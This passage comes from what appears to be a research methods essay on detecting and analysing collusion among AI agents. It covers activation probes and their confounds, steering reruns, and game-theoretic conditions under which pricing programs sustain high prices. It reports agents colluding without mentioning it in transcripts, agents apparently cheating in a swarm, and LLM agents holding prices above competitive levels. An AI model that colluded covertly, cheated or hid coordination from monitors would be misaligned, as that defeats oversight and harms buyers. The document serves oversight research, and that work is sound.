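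Attribution takes much less compute than a rerun and ranks every agent at once. I would use the ranking, like the predictions of Cha and colleagues, only to choose which decisions to replay.

### Looking inside the model

A log contains what the agents wrote and did, but an agent can decide to collude without writing it down. Some researchers therefore look at a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something, such as collusion, from these numbers. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-colluding one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

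Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had secret instructions to collude. They then tested the probes on blackjack games in which colluding players signalled publicly about the cards. On each of four models, the best way of combining the agents' scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. The probes transferred only partly to environments where agents had begun to collude without instructions. In one of these, the agents mentioned the coordination in 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so reading the transcripts would have missed nearly all of the collusion.

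The near-perfect scores have a serious weakness. In the training data, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the instruction and declined it:

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Earlier type of probe, colluders and decliners | 0.46 |
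| Probe trained to separate colluders from decliners | 1.00 |
| The same probe, with the instruction removed from the context | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

The earlier type of probe could not distinguish agents that had agreed to collude from agents that had refused. The second probe seemed to distinguish them, but mostly by relying on text such as the note in the refusing agents' context saying that they had declined. The last row is the best evidence that activations reflect the decision itself, because all the agents in it had the same prompt and chose for themselves. The signal is still too weak for a reliable alarm, since the probe catches 45% of attempts at a threshold that gives one false alarm per hundred harmless episodes.

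Mohsin and Rahman also trained the goal into some agents' weights, with no instruction in the context, and the probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995. This score may overstate how well the probes detect a goal, because they may also detect other effects of the extra training.

A researcher who wants to know what led to collusion should score the agents before the collusive act. In the committee task, a simple rule based only on the votes reaches 0.990 when applied after the vote but detects nothing before it.

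A probe can show which agents had decided to collude at a given moment in the original run, which a rerun can't. Researchers can recover the activations by feeding the stored transcript back into the same model, so they don't need to have saved them. For the DeepMind swarm, this might show whether agents moved towards cheating before or after they opened the library. It would require a probe trained on similar free choices, as well as access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for Gemini.

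The activations may still accompany the behaviour without contributing to it. To test whether they contribute, a researcher has to change them while the model is running, which is called steering. Mohsin and Rahman use causal language only for this kind of test. The natural design is a controlled rerun with three arms. One arm shifts the activations away from the pattern that the probe associates with collusion, a placebo arm shifts them by the same amount in a random direction, and the third changes nothing.

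### Working it out on paper

If the agents' learning rule is simple enough, mathematics can replace the experiment. The analyst writes down the rule, assumes that the agents have reached some pattern of behavior, and checks whether the rule would ever move them away from it.

Asker's two programs are simple enough that we can prove what they will charge in all future rounds, which no number of simulations could do. When both charge 8.89, each earns 3.445 a round, and each update moves the estimate for that price a tenth of the remaining way towards 3.445. So the estimate always stays between its current value and 3.445. If every other estimate in both tables is below that range, neither program will ever change its price.

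The same approach shows why the fuller learning rule brings prices close to cost. A program that charged 8.79 would win all the buyers and earn 6.79, and the fuller rule moves the program's estimate for that price towards 6.79 even if the program never charges it. The estimate must eventually pass 3.445, and the program will then undercut. If two programs charge the same price, m above cost, each earns m/2. Prices are about 0.1 apart, so undercutting by one step earns about m − 0.1. That is better whenever m is above about 0.2, so no shared price above about 2.20 can last. The only lower shared prices still above cost are 2.03 and 2.13, and all 100 of Asker's simulated runs with this rule ended at 2.13.

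A controlled rerun from round 1,645 would test the same remedy on one pair, whereas the proof covers every pair that follows these rules. But the proof doesn't show how often pairs get stuck at a high price, because that depends on the random starting estimates. Chica and colleagues' proof that chance alone can produce high prices has a similar limit.

The argument also depends on the programs being as simple as Asker's. If they experiment at random, trying 8.79 a few times may raise their estimate for that price enough to break the pattern. If they remember past prices and value future profit, as Calvano's do, the gain from undercutting depends on how the rival has learned to respond. In a neural network, updating the estimate for one price changes the estimates for others. A language-model agent that learns only through its context has no known learning rule to analyse.

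Keppo and colleagues use a kind of mathematics that avoids the learning rule altogether. They ask which prices two firms *could* sustain if each threatened to charge the competitive price forever after the other undercut. Let C be the profit per round at the high price, N the profit at the competitive price, and D what a firm earns in the round when it undercuts. The high price is sustainable if both firms weight each later round by at least

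(D − C) / (D − N)

relative to the round before. In Calvano's market, with both firms at 1.78, C is 323 and N is 222.9, and a firm that undercuts to 1.60 earns 355. The threshold is 32/132.1, or about 0.24, and Calvano's programs use 0.95. They are easily patient enough to sustain this price, but the formula doesn't show whether they will learn to.

If a firm notices undercutting only some of the time, its rival needs more patience to resist the temptation. With a probability ρ of noticing, the rival's threshold becomes

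(D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

In the example, if ρ is one half, the threshold rises to 0.39. If ρ is zero, it rises to 1, and no firm is patient enough.

The fresh starts match the direction of these predictions but not their size. According to the first formula, a pair with one completely impatient firm can't sustain any price above the competitive level, yet such pairs of DeepSeek agents settled at 1.62. Language-model agents may not follow the assumed strategy of permanent punishment, and they don't know the market's demand formula. The formulas are useful for choosing which conditions to test, but not as a substitute for testing them.

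### Choosing a design

In this table, T again stands for the cost of one complete run.

| Question | Access needed | Budget | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the behaviour arise? | A working environment | Often 100T or more; far less for a single early decision | Many fresh starts under one condition |
| Does a condition present from the beginning change that rate? | The same, with control over the condition | 10T to 100T per condition, depending on the size of the effect | Fresh starts under each condition, with the same random events |
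| What would change the behaviour of this particular group? | A complete saved state | A fraction of T per restart if the branch is late | Controlled rerun |
| When did the behaviour become likely? | Complete saved states from several dates | Tens of T | Unchanged restarts from each date |
| Do trained agents punish a deviation, or depend on their partner? | The agents' final strategies | Much less than T | Forced deviation, or new partners |
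| Which of many recorded decisions should be tested first? | Complete logs and a plausible causal model | Seconds to hours of computing | Shapley values, then replays of the top few decisions |
| Which agents had already decided to collude? | Transcripts, the exact model and its activations | Little computing, but many labelled examples | A probe trained with agents that declined |
| Can this learning rule stay at a high price forever? | The exact rule, if it is simple | No runs | Mathematical analysis |
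| What happened in an incident that nobody can restore? | Logs | No new runs for the timeline; several T for an imitation | A timeline of who saw what, then fresh starts in an imitation |
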